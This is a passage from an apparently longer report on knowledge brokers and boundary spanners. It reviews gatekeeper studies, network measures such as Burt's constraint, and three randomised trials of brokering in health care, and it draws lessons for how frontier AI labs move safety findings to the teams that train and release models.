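The departments used their brokers differently. The first had its broker on site two days a week throughout, and its staff completed 18 reviews. The other two started with two days on site each month, later asked for shorter but more frequent visits, and completed five reviews each. The broker mentored 48 people in the first department, compared with 12 and 17 in the others, which put more of their staff through workshops and presentations. Having the broker on site more often may explain only part of the difference,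 because the first department had also committed resources to the work and had a medical officer of health with a clear vision for it.

Both brokers kept daily journals about what helped and what got in the way. Libraries with their own librarians helped, and so did respected colleagues who spoke up for using evidence. Teams were most enthusiastic when they had an important decision to make. Small early reviews were useful pilots because they let a department see whether the method was worth the effort before committing to it.

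Many of the obstacles involved managers. According to the journals, staff tended not to use evidence if senior managers said they supported it but did not use it themselves. Some managers did not understand how long a review takes, so staff were rushed. Teams whose work was prescribed from outside lost interest because they saw no opportunity to change it. Many staff also lacked confidence in their skills, or saw the reviews as an addition to a full workload.

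These are the brokers' own impressions, and a broker whose project has stalled has some incentive to blame management. But their complaints about time and authority closely match what doctors say about guidelines. All three departments had committed to using evidence before the project began, so the obstacles are probably worse elsewhere.

At a frontier lab, the observation about prescribed work is a reason to place a broker with the people who decide how to train or release a model, rather than with a team carrying out someone else's plan.

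### Organisations that broker

An organisation can also do the three jobs and divide them among its staff. Researchers in health policy call such organisations knowledge translation platforms, but the organisations rarely use the term themselves. Schmidt, Mulopo and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge translation platforms*, reviewed the literature and found only one with the term in its name. Under their definition, a platform can be physical or virtual, and it brings different stakeholders together, through a set of knowledge translation activities and outputs, to contribute to decisions about health.

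Schmidt and colleagues sort most of what platforms do into three core functions: knowledge exchange, dialogue and capacity. *A formative evaluation of the TB Think Tank's role and influence*, a study of a South African tuberculosis policy body, describes a similar set, in which knowledge covers finding, preparing and synthesising research, dialogue means setting up discussions of priority questions, and capacity means helping officials to acquire, assess, adapt and apply research. These functions are close to the three jobs of a broker, so a platform that performs any two of them would count as a broker under the rule of Cross and colleagues, even if no single member of its staff would.

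In a Dutch example from Bornbaum and colleagues, a national research organisation acting as a broker produced a report on fertility treatment, and the country's society of obstetrics and gynaecology revised its definition of in vitro fertilisation. The study's methods were too weak for Bornbaum and colleagues to conclude that the brokering caused the revision.

Evaluations of platforms in poorer countries have a similar weakness. *Lessons learned from descriptions and evaluations of knowledge translation platforms*, a systematic review of low- and middle-income countries, found most research on evidence briefs (short documents that set out the research on a policy problem) and deliberative dialogues (meetings to discuss such a problem). People generally saw both as helpful. But none of the evaluations of the platforms' results had a control group or compared the situation before and after,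 so they cannot show uptake. The review also found that high staff turnover was common. An organisation should have an advantage over a single broker because it can outlast any one employee, but it loses some of that advantage if staff keep leaving and taking their contacts with them.

Schmidt and colleagues also found platforms engaging funders, awarding training grants and planning how to sustain and expand their work. These may be sensible activities for an organisation, but they further broaden an already broad idea of what a knowledge broker does.

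### Too many activities to test?

The main criticism of the broker role is that it covers too many activities to test as one thing. Bornbaum and colleagues describe ten activities, which include teaching, synthesising research, filing emails and drafting funding proposals. They found no standard job description and consider brokering hard to standardise because brokers have to respond to whatever their users turn out to need.

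Other authors divide the work differently. Conklin, Lusk and colleagues (2013), in *Knowledge brokers in a knowledge network*, list seven types of activity, most of which concern relations between groups. *Testing Multiple Methods to Effectively Promote Use of a Knowledge Portal*, a study of health policy-makers, lists five types, beginning with raising awareness. *Designing translational workforce development programs* applies the term "knowledge broker" to people who help clinical research staff follow their institution's changing procedures, which need not involve research findings.

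This makes trials hard to interpret. If brokers raise uptake in one hospital, a second hospital cannot tell which of their activities it should pay for. If they fail, their teaching may still have been useful and their other activities a waste of time. Cross and colleagues had a further difficulty because most of their studies combined the broker with other measures, and in some the research team did work one would expect of the broker.

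Researchers can answer this criticism by specifying the jobs and testing them separately. Cross and colleagues began to specify them by coding each of their 16 studies for nine activities, three under each job. In the Canadian trial, one group of departments had access to an online registry of research reviews, a second had the registry and tailored messages, and a third had both and the broker. Comparing the second group with the third shows what the broker added, but cannot separate the effect of her teaching from that of her work connecting people. A trial could separate the two effects by giving some departments training, some a link to researchers, some both and some neither.

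The existing studies do little to support this answer, though it is a good one in principle. Cross and colleagues found no clear pattern connecting particular activities with better results. All 16 of their studies involved capacity building, so they had none without it for comparison. The two studies of American nurses used the same two activities, but adherence to guidelines improved in only one study.

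The jobs may also depend on one another. The Canadian broker used her site visits to gain people's trust as well as to teach them, and the same lesson from a stranger might have had less effect. A trial that tested the jobs separately and together could detect this, but it would need many organisations. The Canadian trial had 36 departments in its broker group alone, which is many times the number of frontier labs.

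## Boundary spanners and how network position shapes what passes

A knowledge broker performs a function, while a boundary spanner holds a position, so a person can be one without being the other. A hospital purchasing officer who deals with drug companies every day is a boundary spanner, but doesn't bring research to the wards or teach anyone to use it. A hospital librarian who searches journals for the nurses, summarises the results and teaches them to judge a study is a broker, even without contacts outside the hospital. Some people are both. *Use of a knowledge broker to establish healthy public policies*, an evaluation of a pilot project in a city district, describes a broker who held a position in both policy and research. It attributes her results to her insider's access to decision-makers and her ability to bring in people from the university. But the pilot had only one broker, so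 her own talents may explain as much as her position does.

Evidence & Policy's *Research brokers, intermediaries and boundary spanners* (2021) summarises a systematic review of 277 articles, which contained 430 separate uses of the three terms, only 37.2 per cent of them with an explicit definition. Health researchers favoured "broker", education researchers "intermediary" and environmental researchers "boundary spanner", so searching for only one term will miss much of the work in other fields.

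### Two tasks at the boundary

Howard Aldrich and Diane Herker argued in 1977 that boundary roles involve two tasks, processing information and representing the organisation to outsiders. McDaniel's *Boundary Spanners As Organizational Communicators* reviews their paper and other early research on the subject.

Organisations face far more outside information than they can use. A boundary spanner selects what seems relevant, summarises it and directs it to the unit that needs it. When the information is complex and hard to quantify, the spanner draws conclusions and passes on only those, a process Aldrich and Herker call uncertainty absorption. Colleagues tend to accept the conclusions, which gives the spanner some power.

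Uncertainty absorption saves everyone time, but, as at the narrow end of the Knowledge-to-Action funnel, the people who act on the conclusion cannot check it. If a policy manager at a frontier lab tells an executive that an outside safety test is nothing to worry about, the executive may never learn how uncertain that conclusion was.

Sales staff, lobbyists and press officers represent the organisation to outsiders and protect its reputation. This work can easily interfere with processing information, because someone whose job is to defend an organisation has a reason to rebut criticism instead of passing it on, and outsiders may be guarded with such a person. *External Communication and Project Performance* (Katz and Tushman, 1979) cites research by Eric von Hippel in which colleagues often made little use of people in representational roles as sources of information. The staff who explain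 a lab's safety policy at conferences may therefore not be the ones who bring outside findings back to its engineers.

Aldrich and Herker also expected boundary spanners to depart from policy sometimes, because they often have newer information than the managers who wrote it. They predicted that as organisations became more complex, they would turn informal boundary work into official posts. This prediction is in tension with Thomas Allen's finding that management cannot create a gatekeeper.

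### Gatekeepers in one corporate laboratory

Katz and Tushman tested whether gatekeepers help the projects they belong to. They studied a large American corporation's research and development facility, which had 345 professional staff and 61 projects. On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, the staff recorded everyone they had spoken to about work. The response rate was 93 per cent, and both parties reported 68 per cent of the conversations within the laboratory.

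A gatekeeper was anyone in the top fifth of staff both for communication within their department and for communication outside the corporation. Twenty of the 60 projects had a gatekeeper. Nine senior managers then rated the technical performance of the projects they knew, on a seven-point scale.

Projects with gatekeepers scored 4.70 on average and those without scored 4.53, which is not a significant difference. But the results varied by type of project. Development projects, which created new products and processes, did better with a gatekeeper (a correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1). Research projects, on subjects such as the physics of glass, did worse (−0.47). Gatekeepers made no significant difference to technical service projects, which improved existing products.

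Katz and Tushman attribute the contrast to language. Scientists in the same field share terms and methods wherever they work, so a researcher can call a peer at another institution directly. Development engineers define their problems in terms of their own company's products and habits, so they may misunderstand outside advice, or fail to explain what they need, unless a colleague translates.

The gatekeepers seem to have done more than relay news. In development projects without a gatekeeper, members' outside contact correlated negatively with performance (−0.45). In projects with one, the correlation was 0.31, and it rose to 0.55 when Katz and Tushman left out the gatekeeper's own conversations. They infer that gatekeepers coached their colleagues in dealing with outsiders. Supervisors who were not gatekeepers could not fill this role. The more outside contact they had, the worse their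 development projects performed (−0.51).

These correlations rest on only eight development projects and five research projects with gatekeepers. The groups did not differ significantly in the demographic characteristics that Katz and Tushman checked, such as age and education, but a successful project may give its engineers more time to talk to outsiders, or may attract well-connected people. The managers rated matters such as budgets, schedules and innovativeness, and nobody traced an outside finding into a product, so the study does not measure uptake.

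In an earlier study, summarised by McDaniel, Tushman found more boundary roles in projects with complex work or a changing environment. Such roles do not necessarily help in the projects where they are more common. Tushman and Thomas Scanlan later found that staff named boundary spanners as valuable sources of new ideas, and that a reputation for technical competence mattered more than rank.

Katz and Tushman warn that people with a great deal of outside contact are often isolated within their own organisation and perform poorly, so outside contacts alone do not make someone a gatekeeper. A lab that identified its gatekeepers by counting conference invitations would probably pick some of the wrong people.

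If the result carries over to AI, a lab's safety researchers can deal directly with outside safety researchers, since they read the same papers, while its product engineers are more likely to need a colleague who can translate. But frontier labs often mix research and development in one team. Confidentiality, a barrier Katz and Tushman did not study, can also stop two people from talking even when they understand each other.

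### Five brokerage positions

In 1989, Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez developed a more precise way to describe an intermediary's position. They considered chains of three people in which the first reaches the third only through the second, and classified the brokerage by which groups the three belong to. Waring (2019) applies the scheme to knowledge brokers and calls the consultant by another of the scheme's names, "itinerant broker". The broker is the middle person in each chain below.

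| Type | The chain | Where the broker belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Hospital nurse → hospital pharmacist → hospital doctor | In the same group as both others |
| Gatekeeper | University researcher → hospital pharmacist → hospital doctor | In the receiver's group |
| Representative | Hospital doctor → hospital pharmacist → university researcher | In the sender's group |
| Consultant | Hospital nurse → university researcher → hospital doctor | Outside the group that the other two share |
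| Liaison | University researcher → independent adviser → hospital doctor | In a third group, with the other two in different groups |

One person can occupy several of these positions in a week. The Canadian physiotherapists were gatekeepers when they taught colleagues to use the researchers' movement tests, and representatives when they took colleagues' questions back to the researchers. The McMaster brokers who worked in Ontario health departments were representatives when they brought in their own university's research, liaisons when they brought in research from elsewhere, and consultants if they put two members of a department in touch.

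A broker's position affects what they can do about a finding. A gatekeeper sees the receiving colleagues every day and can notice whether they have changed anything. A liaison has to persuade both sides to listen and may never see what happens next, but is less likely to seem like an advocate for either.

In this scheme, a person's type depends heavily on how the analyst defines the groups. A doctor who also does research at a teaching hospital could be grouped with the researchers, the clinicians or both, and her type changes with that choice. Analysts can count how often each person occupies each position, but the counts measure opportunities to pass something on, not whether anything useful passed.

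### Structural holes

*Structural Holes* (1992), by the sociologist Ronald Burt, gives the best-known account of why such positions are valuable. A structural hole is a gap between people or groups who have no contact with each other. Someone with ties on both sides hears different things from each, often hears them early, and can decide what to tell the other side.

Burt measured this advantage with a number called constraint, which is low when a person's contacts are separate from one another. For person i it is:

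c_i = Σ_j (p_ij + Σ_q p_iq p_qj)²

Here p_ij is the share of i's relationship time and effort that goes to contact j. The inner sum covers indirect connections. For every other contact q, it multiplies the share that i gives to q by the share that q gives to j. The formula adds the direct and indirect shares for each contact, squares the result, and sums over all contacts.

Suppose Maya has two contacts, a researcher and a doctor, and divides her effort equally between them, so each direct share is 0.5. If the researcher and the doctor do not know each other, there are no indirect connections, and her constraint is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

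If the doctor and the researcher do know each other, and each splits their effort equally between Maya and the other, Maya also has an indirect connection to each of them through the other, worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Adding her direct connection of 0.5 gives 0.75 for each contact, so her constraint is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125.

When Maya's constraint is 0.5, the researcher can reach the doctor only through her, and each probably tells her things the other could not. When it is 1.125, the two can reach each other directly, and either could have told her much of what she hears from the other. Constraint is not a percentage and can exceed one, as it does here. It also depends on the number of contacts. A person with four equal ties to people who don't know one another has a constraint of 0.25, half of Maya's lower figure.

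Low constraint does not mean that research reaches anyone who can use it. A person who connects two research groups that don't treat patients has the same constraint, 0.5, as Maya. The formula does not measure what people discuss, or whether they trust each other or have the authority to act.

Burt's evidence also mostly concerns benefits to the brokers themselves. In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004), he studied managers at a large American electronics company. Those whose networks spanned structural holes tended to have better pay and evaluations, and senior managers were more likely to judge their ideas valuable. An idea judged valuable counts as uptake only once somebody carries it out.

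### Keeping people apart or introducing them

Maya can profit from the gap between her contacts by keeping it open. Burt called this strategy *tertius gaudens* ("the third who benefits"), a term he borrowed from the sociologist Georg Simmel. Such a broker may play two people off against each other or make sure that both keep needing her.

In 2005, David Obstfeld described the opposite strategy, *tertius iungens* ("the third who joins"), in which a broker introduces people to each other or helps people who have already met to work together. In the engineering division of a car manufacturer, he found that people who leaned towards this strategy were more involved in innovation, as were people whose contacts knew one another. This is a correlation, so involvement in innovation may also lead people to make introductions.

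Maya raises her own constraint from 0.5 to as much as 1.125 by introducing the researcher to the doctor. The introduction makes her easier to replace, but it is also a linkage agent's job done well, so an employer who judges brokers by how many people depend on them rewards the wrong behaviour.

Brokers usually help uptake more by introducing people than by relaying information between them. Someone who wants to apply a finding will have questions that the broker cannot answer, and may have objections that the researcher ought to hear in full. The relationship can also continue after the broker leaves. In Katz and Tushman's development projects, engineers seemed to get more from their own outside contacts when a gatekeeper was present, which fits this view.

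A full introduction is not always necessary or possible. A doctor can learn that a recommended dose has changed without meeting the pharmacologist. At a frontier lab, confidentiality may prevent a full introduction, because an intermediary can have permission to see internal results that an outside researcher cannot. The two sides then have to rely on the intermediary's account of each other, so it matters a great deal whether the intermediary gains from keeping them apart.

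### When contact is not enough

Two people can be in regular contact without either being able to use what the other knows. Paul Carlile's *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (2004) distinguishes three kinds of boundary between groups, each requiring a different kind of work.

At a syntactic boundary, the groups share a vocabulary and agree on what it means, so they only need to transfer information, for example in an email about a new dose. At a semantic boundary, they interpret the same information differently, and someone has to translate. An outside researcher may call an AI model "robust" because it withstood a particular set of attacks, while a product manager takes the word to mean that the model will behave well with customers.

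A pragmatic boundary is harder to cross because the groups have different interests. New knowledge may devalue a skill that people spent years acquiring, or burden one group for the benefit of another. The groups then have to transform what they know and do, which involves negotiation. For example, a product team may fully understand a safety finding and still resist it because it would delay their product by two months.

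Carlile argues that a boundary becomes harder to cross as the situation becomes more novel, because existing terms and agreements no longer fit. A common mistake is to treat every boundary as a problem of transfer and send a clearer summary to someone who understood the first one. Waring, Clarke and Vickers (2020) applied the three boundaries to health research in *A comparative ethnographic study of collective knowledge brokering*. A broker can handle most transfer and translation, but transformation often needs a manager who can decide who will bear the burden.

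The strength of a tie also affects what passes through it. For *The Search-Transfer Problem* (1999), Morten Hansen studied 120 product development projects in 41 divisions of a large electronics company. Weak ties between divisions, meaning infrequent and distant contact, helped teams find useful knowledge elsewhere in the company. These ties sped up projects when the knowledge was simple but slowed them down when it was complex, because complex knowledge tended to need a strong tie to transfer.

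Hansen measured how quickly teams in one company finished their work, so the result may not hold for hospitals or between separate organisations. But people plausibly need repeated conversations to learn something that is hard to write down or depends on a larger system. The broker who served 30 Canadian health departments was required to contact each participant only once a month. That would be enough to tell a manager about a new review, but probably too little to change how a whole department appraised evidence. Similarly, a lab engineer might hear about a monitoring method from a conference acquaintance and then need weeks of help to make it work with the lab's software.

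The receiving organisation also needs some relevant knowledge of its own. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal (1990) defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. This capacity depends largely on what the firm already knows, so a firm that does its own research in a field gets more from other people's. A gatekeeper cannot supply all of this capacity, because colleagues have to know enough to use what the gatekeeper brings them.

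Frontier labs probably have more absorptive capacity than most hospitals, since they employ many people who can read a technical safety paper and repeat its experiments. But those people may work on a safety team while another team trains or releases the model. Absorptive capacity is also only the ability to use research, so a lab with plenty of it can still choose not to act.

### What the work costs the person

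People who work between two groups may be trusted by neither. McDaniel's review describes work by J. Stacy Adams, who argued in 1976 that boundary spanners have to represent their organisation to outsiders and explain the outsiders' views to colleagues. Their colleagues may therefore doubt their loyalty and watch them closely, while outsiders doubt their credibility. An earlier study by Robert Keller and Winford Holland found that the pressure on boundary spanners can be strong when the two organisations' goals conflict.

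Workload is another problem. Boundary spanning may bring a team useful outside contacts, but *A Multilevel Investigation of Antecedents and Consequences of Team Member Boundary-Spanning Behavior* (2007) found that it increased role overload for the individuals who did it, which in turn harmed their teams' viability.

Kislov, Wilson and Boaden (2017), in *The ‘dark side’ of knowledge brokering*, find similar problems among health care brokers. Some brokers reported hostility and scepticism from other professionals, and felt isolated or incompetent among them. Many lacked a clear role, an established career path or much chance of promotion. Their employers often treated brokering as less important than the core business. Clinicians, managers and researchers who had become brokers might then go back to conventional jobs that offered more credibility and security, taking their knowledge and contacts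 with them.

Kislov and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the mix of jobs that brokers do. Information management produces results that managers can count, so it tends to crowd out teaching and linking. In one project, specialist nurses working as brokers were meant to help primary care staff use an audit of patients with chronic disease. The nurses found it much easier to run the electronic audit themselves than to get clinicians to change their practice in response. The project met its formal targets, but it is doubtful that the clinicians learned much or that the improvement could last.

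No single professional background suits all the work, either. Clinicians have credibility with other clinicians but may lack management skills, while managers may struggle to appraise evidence. Researchers' priorities may be quite different from those of the people they are meant to help. Professional rank also matters, and nurses can find it hard to broker clinical knowledge to doctors. Kislov, Hodgson and Boaden (2016) likewise conclude in *Professionals as knowledge brokers* that brokers' professional expertise and authority limit what they can do.

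*Stateless nomads, with little to trade* (Chew, 2021) describes brokers who dealt with their uncertain position by settling on one side. Some moved towards practice, where people wanted at least some of their skills, but they achieved far less than the founders of the role had hoped. Chew concludes that brokers need enough of what each side values to resist being marginalised. This could be difficult at a frontier lab, which may value discretion, because academic researchers gain standing by publishing and a broker who keeps the lab's secrets will have less to publish.

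The title "broker" can itself be a handicap. *University-Based Researchers as Knowledge Brokers for Climate Policies and Action* reports that researchers in Bangladesh disliked the word because it suggested opportunism and exploitation.

Corporate gatekeepers did much better. Katz and Tushman returned to their laboratory about five years later and reported the results in *An Investigation Into the Managerial Roles and Career Paths of Gatekeepers* (1981). Of 15 project supervisors who had been gatekeepers, 12 were still there, 11 of them in higher management posts. Among 43 supervisors who had not been gatekeepers, 37 per cent had risen in management and another 28 per cent on a separate technical ladder.

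It is unclear whether the company was rewarding the gatekeepers for gatekeeping. Other supervisors who rose in management had about as many contacts inside the company as the gatekeepers, but only about a third as many outside it. Supervisors promoted on the technical ladder had far fewer internal contacts. Internal contacts therefore seem to have mattered more for a management career than external ones. The gatekeepers had ordinary jobs as engineers and supervisors, so their careers never depended on a brokering post.

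Kislov and colleagues' main remedy is to give brokering to a team instead of an individual. A team can combine clinical, managerial and research skills, and it is less likely to become a bottleneck or lose everything when one person leaves. They also want employers to treat brokering as core business, offer brokers promotion, and connect them with others who do the same work. Brokering could be part of a conventional job, and organisations could look for employees who already do it informally.

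The Bristol Knowledge Mobilisation Team tried something close to this. *Collective knowledge brokering* describes its four managers and three academics, who worked with the local bodies that plan and buy health care and with academic researchers in primary care. The study drew on the brokers' own logs, essays, interviews and a workshop, which are useful sources on how the team worked but weak evidence that it raised uptake. Kislov and colleagues' paper is an essay based on selected studies and personal experience, so their remedies are sensible but untested.

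*Who are boundary spanners and how can we support them*, written by boundary spanners in environmental science, goes further and calls for a recognised profession. Professional status might solve the career problem, but it could weaken the informal trust that makes some intermediaries useful. Katz and Tushman point out that engineers have to feel safe bringing mistakes and naive questions to a gatekeeper, and may stop if the role becomes official. They suggest that managers make existing gatekeepers easier to reach, for example by seating them near the engineers who need them. Even then, newcomers may need time to build contacts, since every gatekeeper in the laboratory had been with the same project group for at least two years.

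## Three randomised trials of knowledge brokers

Most studies of brokering have no comparison group, but three randomised trials do, two in Canada and one in Australia and New Zealand. Each randomly assigned whole organisations to a broker or to a cheaper alternative, such as a document or a series of emails. None found that the broker raised uptake more than the cheaper alternative. These results are limited evidence against brokers, because the trials could have missed a useful effect and their brokers had little time for each organisation.

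### Emails and a broker in Canadian health departments

The first trial included the broker who served 30 Canadian health departments. As reported in *A randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of knowledge translation and exchange*, Dobbins, Hanna and colleagues (2009) invited all 141 public health departments in Canada, and 108 agreed to take part. The team grouped departments by the size of the population they served, and a computer assigned 36 to each of three conditions. One person responded on behalf of each department, usually whoever was most directly responsible for decisions about promoting healthy body weight in children.

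One group had access to health-evidence.ca, a free website with seven sound systematic reviews on children's weight, each with a short summary of what it meant for policy. A second group also received tailored messages, which are evidence summaries sent to a named decision-maker and matched to the decisions that person makes. In practice, these were seven weekly emails, each linking to one review and its summary. The tailoring was modest, since everyone received the same seven reviews. The third group had the website, the same emails and a broker for a year.

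Interviewers telephoned participants twice before the year began and once after it ended. For the primary outcome, participants rated from one to seven how much research evidence had figured in a recent programme decision. The other outcome was how many of 11 evidence-based policies and programmes the department was running, such as work in small groups or campaigning for more physical education in schools. This count measures uptake more directly, though it also relied on participants' reports.

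The paper reports the website group's scores and how far the other groups differed from them. Adding the differences to the website group's scores gives the following averages.

| Group | Rated use of evidence (1–7), start | End | Programmes (of 11), start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 5.43 | 6.17 | 6.50 | 6.22 |
| Website and messages | 5.61 | 5.93 | 5.49 | 6.88 |
| Website, messages and broker | 5.45 | 6.10 | 6.53 | 6.06 |

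Ratings rose in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. The website group's rating rose the most, although the group ended the year with slightly fewer programmes than it started with. People can evidently feel they are using more evidence without doing anything different. Dobbins and colleagues concede that the rating was probably too vague to be reliable.

The number of programmes did differ between the groups. Relative to the website group, departments that received messages gained 1.67 programmes (95 per cent confidence interval 0.37 to 2.97). Departments that also had a broker changed by −0.19 (−1.50 to 1.12). The trial is therefore often cited as evidence that a few targeted emails work better than a broker.

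But the message group started about one programme behind the other two and finished only 0.66 ahead of the website group. The starting gap arose by chance, because the computer had assigned departments at random. Some of it would reflect lasting differences between departments, and some would be noise, such as a manager forgetting a programme during the interview. Noise tends not to recur, so a group whose first score was low by chance usually scores higher at the next measurement, even without an intervention. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

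In this trial, scores varied more within a department over time (a standard deviation of 2.06) than between departments (1.38). Given those figures, roughly 50 to 70 per cent of a gap that arose by chance would close by itself, depending on how much the two early interviews shared the same errors. That would account for 0.5 to 0.7 of the 1.67 programmes, leaving an effect of about one programme with a confidence interval that probably came close to zero.

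The broker group's result is another reason for caution, because these departments received the same seven emails and gained nothing. If the emails added more than one programme, the broker must have cancelled the benefit. Dobbins and colleagues suggest that teaching people to question their practice and appraise studies may have slowed decisions, or that a complicated service diluted a simple message. Either is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the emails had a smaller effect than the headline figure.

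The interval for the broker is also wide. It includes a gain of about one programme over the website, which is roughly the size of the emails' effect after allowing for regression to the mean.

#### Departments that valued research

Dobbins and colleagues also asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how highly their department valued research evidence in its decisions. They expected departments with low scores to improve less. But in departments that scored four, the broker group improved most and the message group improved a little. In those that scored six, the message group improved a good deal, while the broker group ended with fewer programmes. The website group hardly changed at either score. The pattern was statistically significant (p < 0.03).

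A plausible explanation is that a department that already values research may need only the right review at the right time, whereas one that does not may need someone to teach its staff and make the case for using evidence. Departments that already valued research may also have found the broker unnecessary, or have reconsidered existing programmes with her and dropped some.

However, this is one interaction in a trial that measured many characteristics of departments and their staff. Two similar measures, including whether supervisors expected staff to use research, showed similar trends, but the differences were no longer significant when the team analysed several organisational characteristics together. Later reviews repeat the finding, according to *Assessing the impact of knowledge communication and dissemination strategies*, but they seem to be citing this trial rather than new ones.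 If the pattern is real, a frontier lab's product team probably needs a broker more than its safety researchers do, as Katz and Tushman's results also suggest.

#### How far to trust the measurements

In 30 per cent of departments, different people answered the first and last surveys. The new respondent may have known of different programmes, which could look like a change in the department. Several divisions worked on children's weight, so one person could easily be unaware of the others' programmes. Twenty departments did not complete the final survey, though the losses were similar across the groups.

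It is also unclear which outcome the team originally considered more important. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Is a knowledge broker more effective than other strategies* (2007), lists evidence-based programme components among the primary outcomes and the extent to which staff considered research among the secondary ones. The published paper reverses this order. The entry also describes a control group with no intervention, which does not appear in the paper. Researchers register trials partly to commit to a plan before they see the data, but this team registered theirs in December 2007, nearly two years after the follow-up survey, so the entry cannot settle the question.

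### Weekend staffing in 132 hospitals

The second trial had a more objective outcome, because hospitals could count the services they delivered. *Effectiveness of knowledge brokering and recommendation dissemination for influencing healthcare resource allocation* (Sarkies, Robins and colleagues, 2021) reports an attempt to get managers in Australia and New Zealand to change where physiotherapists, occupational therapists and other allied health staff worked at weekends. An earlier review had found that extra weekend services shortened stays in rehabilitation units by more than two days, but that their benefit on general medical and surgical wards was unclear. Australian hospitals nevertheless offered weekend physiotherapy on about 60 per cent of acute wards and only 30 per cent of subacute ones, which include rehabilitation units.

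The team recommended that hospitals deliver at weekends no more than 0.1 per cent of their allied health services on general wards and 10 to 20 per cent of those in rehabilitation units. A hospital group that met both targets was fully aligned with the recommendations, and one that met a single target was partly aligned.

Some managers made staffing decisions for several hospitals at once, so the team randomised clusters, each a hospital or network that made its own decisions. The 45 clusters contained 132 hospitals and 833 wards. Fifteen clusters carried on as usual, 16 received the recommendations by email, and 14 received the same document and access to a broker. The broker had a doctorate and an allied health background, and worked by webinar, telephone and email. The team measured how closely staffing decisions matched the recommendations a year later.

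None of the broker or control clusters moved towards the recommendations. Three clusters that received only the document moved from no alignment to partial alignment. No cluster in any group reached full alignment.

#### Why the main estimate is uninformative

Sarkies and colleagues compared the broker with usual practice and reported a coefficient of 1.24, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −6,993 to 6,995. The coefficient is the logarithm of an odds ratio, so zero means no difference and five means that one group's odds are almost 150 times the other's. An interval this wide includes every effect a broker could have, whether helpful or harmful.

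The likely cause is that no control cluster was even partly aligned at either measurement. The observed odds of alignment in that group were therefore zero, and the ratio of another group's odds to zero has no finite value. This kind of model then has no finite best estimate, so the software reports a more or less arbitrary number with an enormous margin of error. The p-value of 1.000 results from the same problem, so it is not firm evidence of no effect.

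Sarkies and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of statistical power. The trial was too small. In its protocol, *Implementation of evidence-based weekend service recommendations for allied health managers*, Sarkies, White and colleagues (2018) called for at least 25 clusters in each group, and assumed that half of the clusters in an intervention group would become fully aligned, compared with a tenth of the controls. But a larger trial analysed in the same way would have had the same problem if none of its control clusters had changed.

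The raw counts are more useful than the model, but they are also weak evidence. Of the clusters with no alignment at the start, 14 were in the document group and 15 in the control group. If the document had no effect and three of these 29 clusters changed, all three would be in the document group about one time in ten.

The broker group had even less opportunity to show a difference. Eight of its 14 clusters were partly aligned before the trial began, compared with one in the document group and none among the controls. Much of this imbalance probably arose because five broker clusters provided no weekend allied health service, and a hospital with no weekend service automatically meets the target for general wards. Only six broker clusters started with no alignment. If these had changed at the same rate as those in the document group, there would still have been about a one in four chance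 that none of them changed. At least one broker cluster went from partial alignment to none.

The ward-level analysis was more informative. The odds of alignment in broker wards were 0.89 times those in control wards (interval 0.58 to 1.35, converted from the published coefficient), so a very large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible. About 30 per cent of broker wards had no follow-up data on alignment, and the team estimated the missing values statistically.

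One secondary analysis favoured the broker. Patients' average stay was 0.71 days (0.05 to 1.38) shorter than in the control group after adjustment for ward location and type. But more than three-quarters of broker wards did not supply this figure at follow-up, and it is hard to see how a broker could have shortened stays without changing staffing, which was the broker's task.

#### Managers who did not want the advice

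The broker offered a limited service, and managers used little of it. Under the protocol, each cluster was to receive a one-hour consultation, a one-hour webinar and monthly contact. The broker held 17 webinars. Six to 18 managers attended each of the first ones, and two to eight attended the later ones. Two clusters took part in more than two webinars, and another two never engaged. Managers who declined mostly said they wanted to make the decision internally.

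Some managers also had reasons to dislike the recommendations. Most of the managers came from the allied health professions, and the advice for general wards was to withdraw their own colleagues' services on evidence they considered unclear. Sarkies and colleagues report that managers welcomed the advice to expand weekend rehabilitation, and cite earlier research in which staff saw cuts on general wards as a threat to their professional identity.

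*Mechanism mapping to advance research on implementation strategies* uses the example of knowledge brokering with hospital managers to show how an implementation strategy can fail at a single step. The broker has to build a relationship with managers, offer them evidence and teach them to use it, but none of this helps if they don't find the evidence credible. In the paper's example, managers did not accept the evidence about staffing.

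The conflict of interests made this what Paul Carlile calls a pragmatic boundary, which a broker can do little to overcome through a webinar.

### A remote broker in 123 primary care teams

In the third trial, *The effectiveness of generic emails versus a remote knowledge broker*, Minian, Ahad and colleagues (2021) sought a much smaller change from clinicians. They worked with Ontario's Family Health Teams, primary care practices staffed by several professions. The teams already offered smokers counselling and free nicotine replacement. Treatment for low mood helps smokers with current or past depression to quit, so the researchers wanted staff to offer these patients a self-help booklet on managing mood.

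A computer assigned 62 teams to a broker and 61 to monthly emails with general advice on treating smokers with mood disorders. The researchers had also invited all the teams to two webinars on the subject. The broker, who had a master's degree and experience in mental health and addiction, gave telephone and email support to the person leading the programme in each practice, as often as that person needed. In both groups, the programme's software identified eligible patients and prompted staff to offer the booklet.

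In the broker group, 437 of 1,486 eligible patients (29.4 per cent) accepted the booklet, compared with 345 of 1,277 (27.0 per cent) in the email group. The gap of 2.4 percentage points was well short of the six points the trial was designed to detect, and it disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients and practices (odds ratio 0.93, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.60 to 1.43). Among patients who answered the survey, about 30 per cent of the broker group and 29 per cent of the email group had stopped smoking six months later.

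The trial had less statistical power than planned, although it recruited more patients than planned and Minian and colleagues call it adequately powered. Patients in the same practice resembled one another far more than the researchers had expected, because staff in some practices offered the booklet routinely and others rarely did. Each additional patient from the same practice therefore added little new information. The intra-cluster correlation, which measures this resemblance, was 0.14 instead of the expected 0.032. By the usual formula, this reduced the information in the trial to about a third of what the team had planned, so the trial could reliably detect a gap of roughly ten points instead of six.

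The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.60 to 1.43. If 27 per cent of patients accept the booklet with emails alone, that corresponds to between 18 and 35 per cent accepting it with a broker. This range includes a six-point benefit, so the trial did not rule out the effect being tested.

#### What the broker cost

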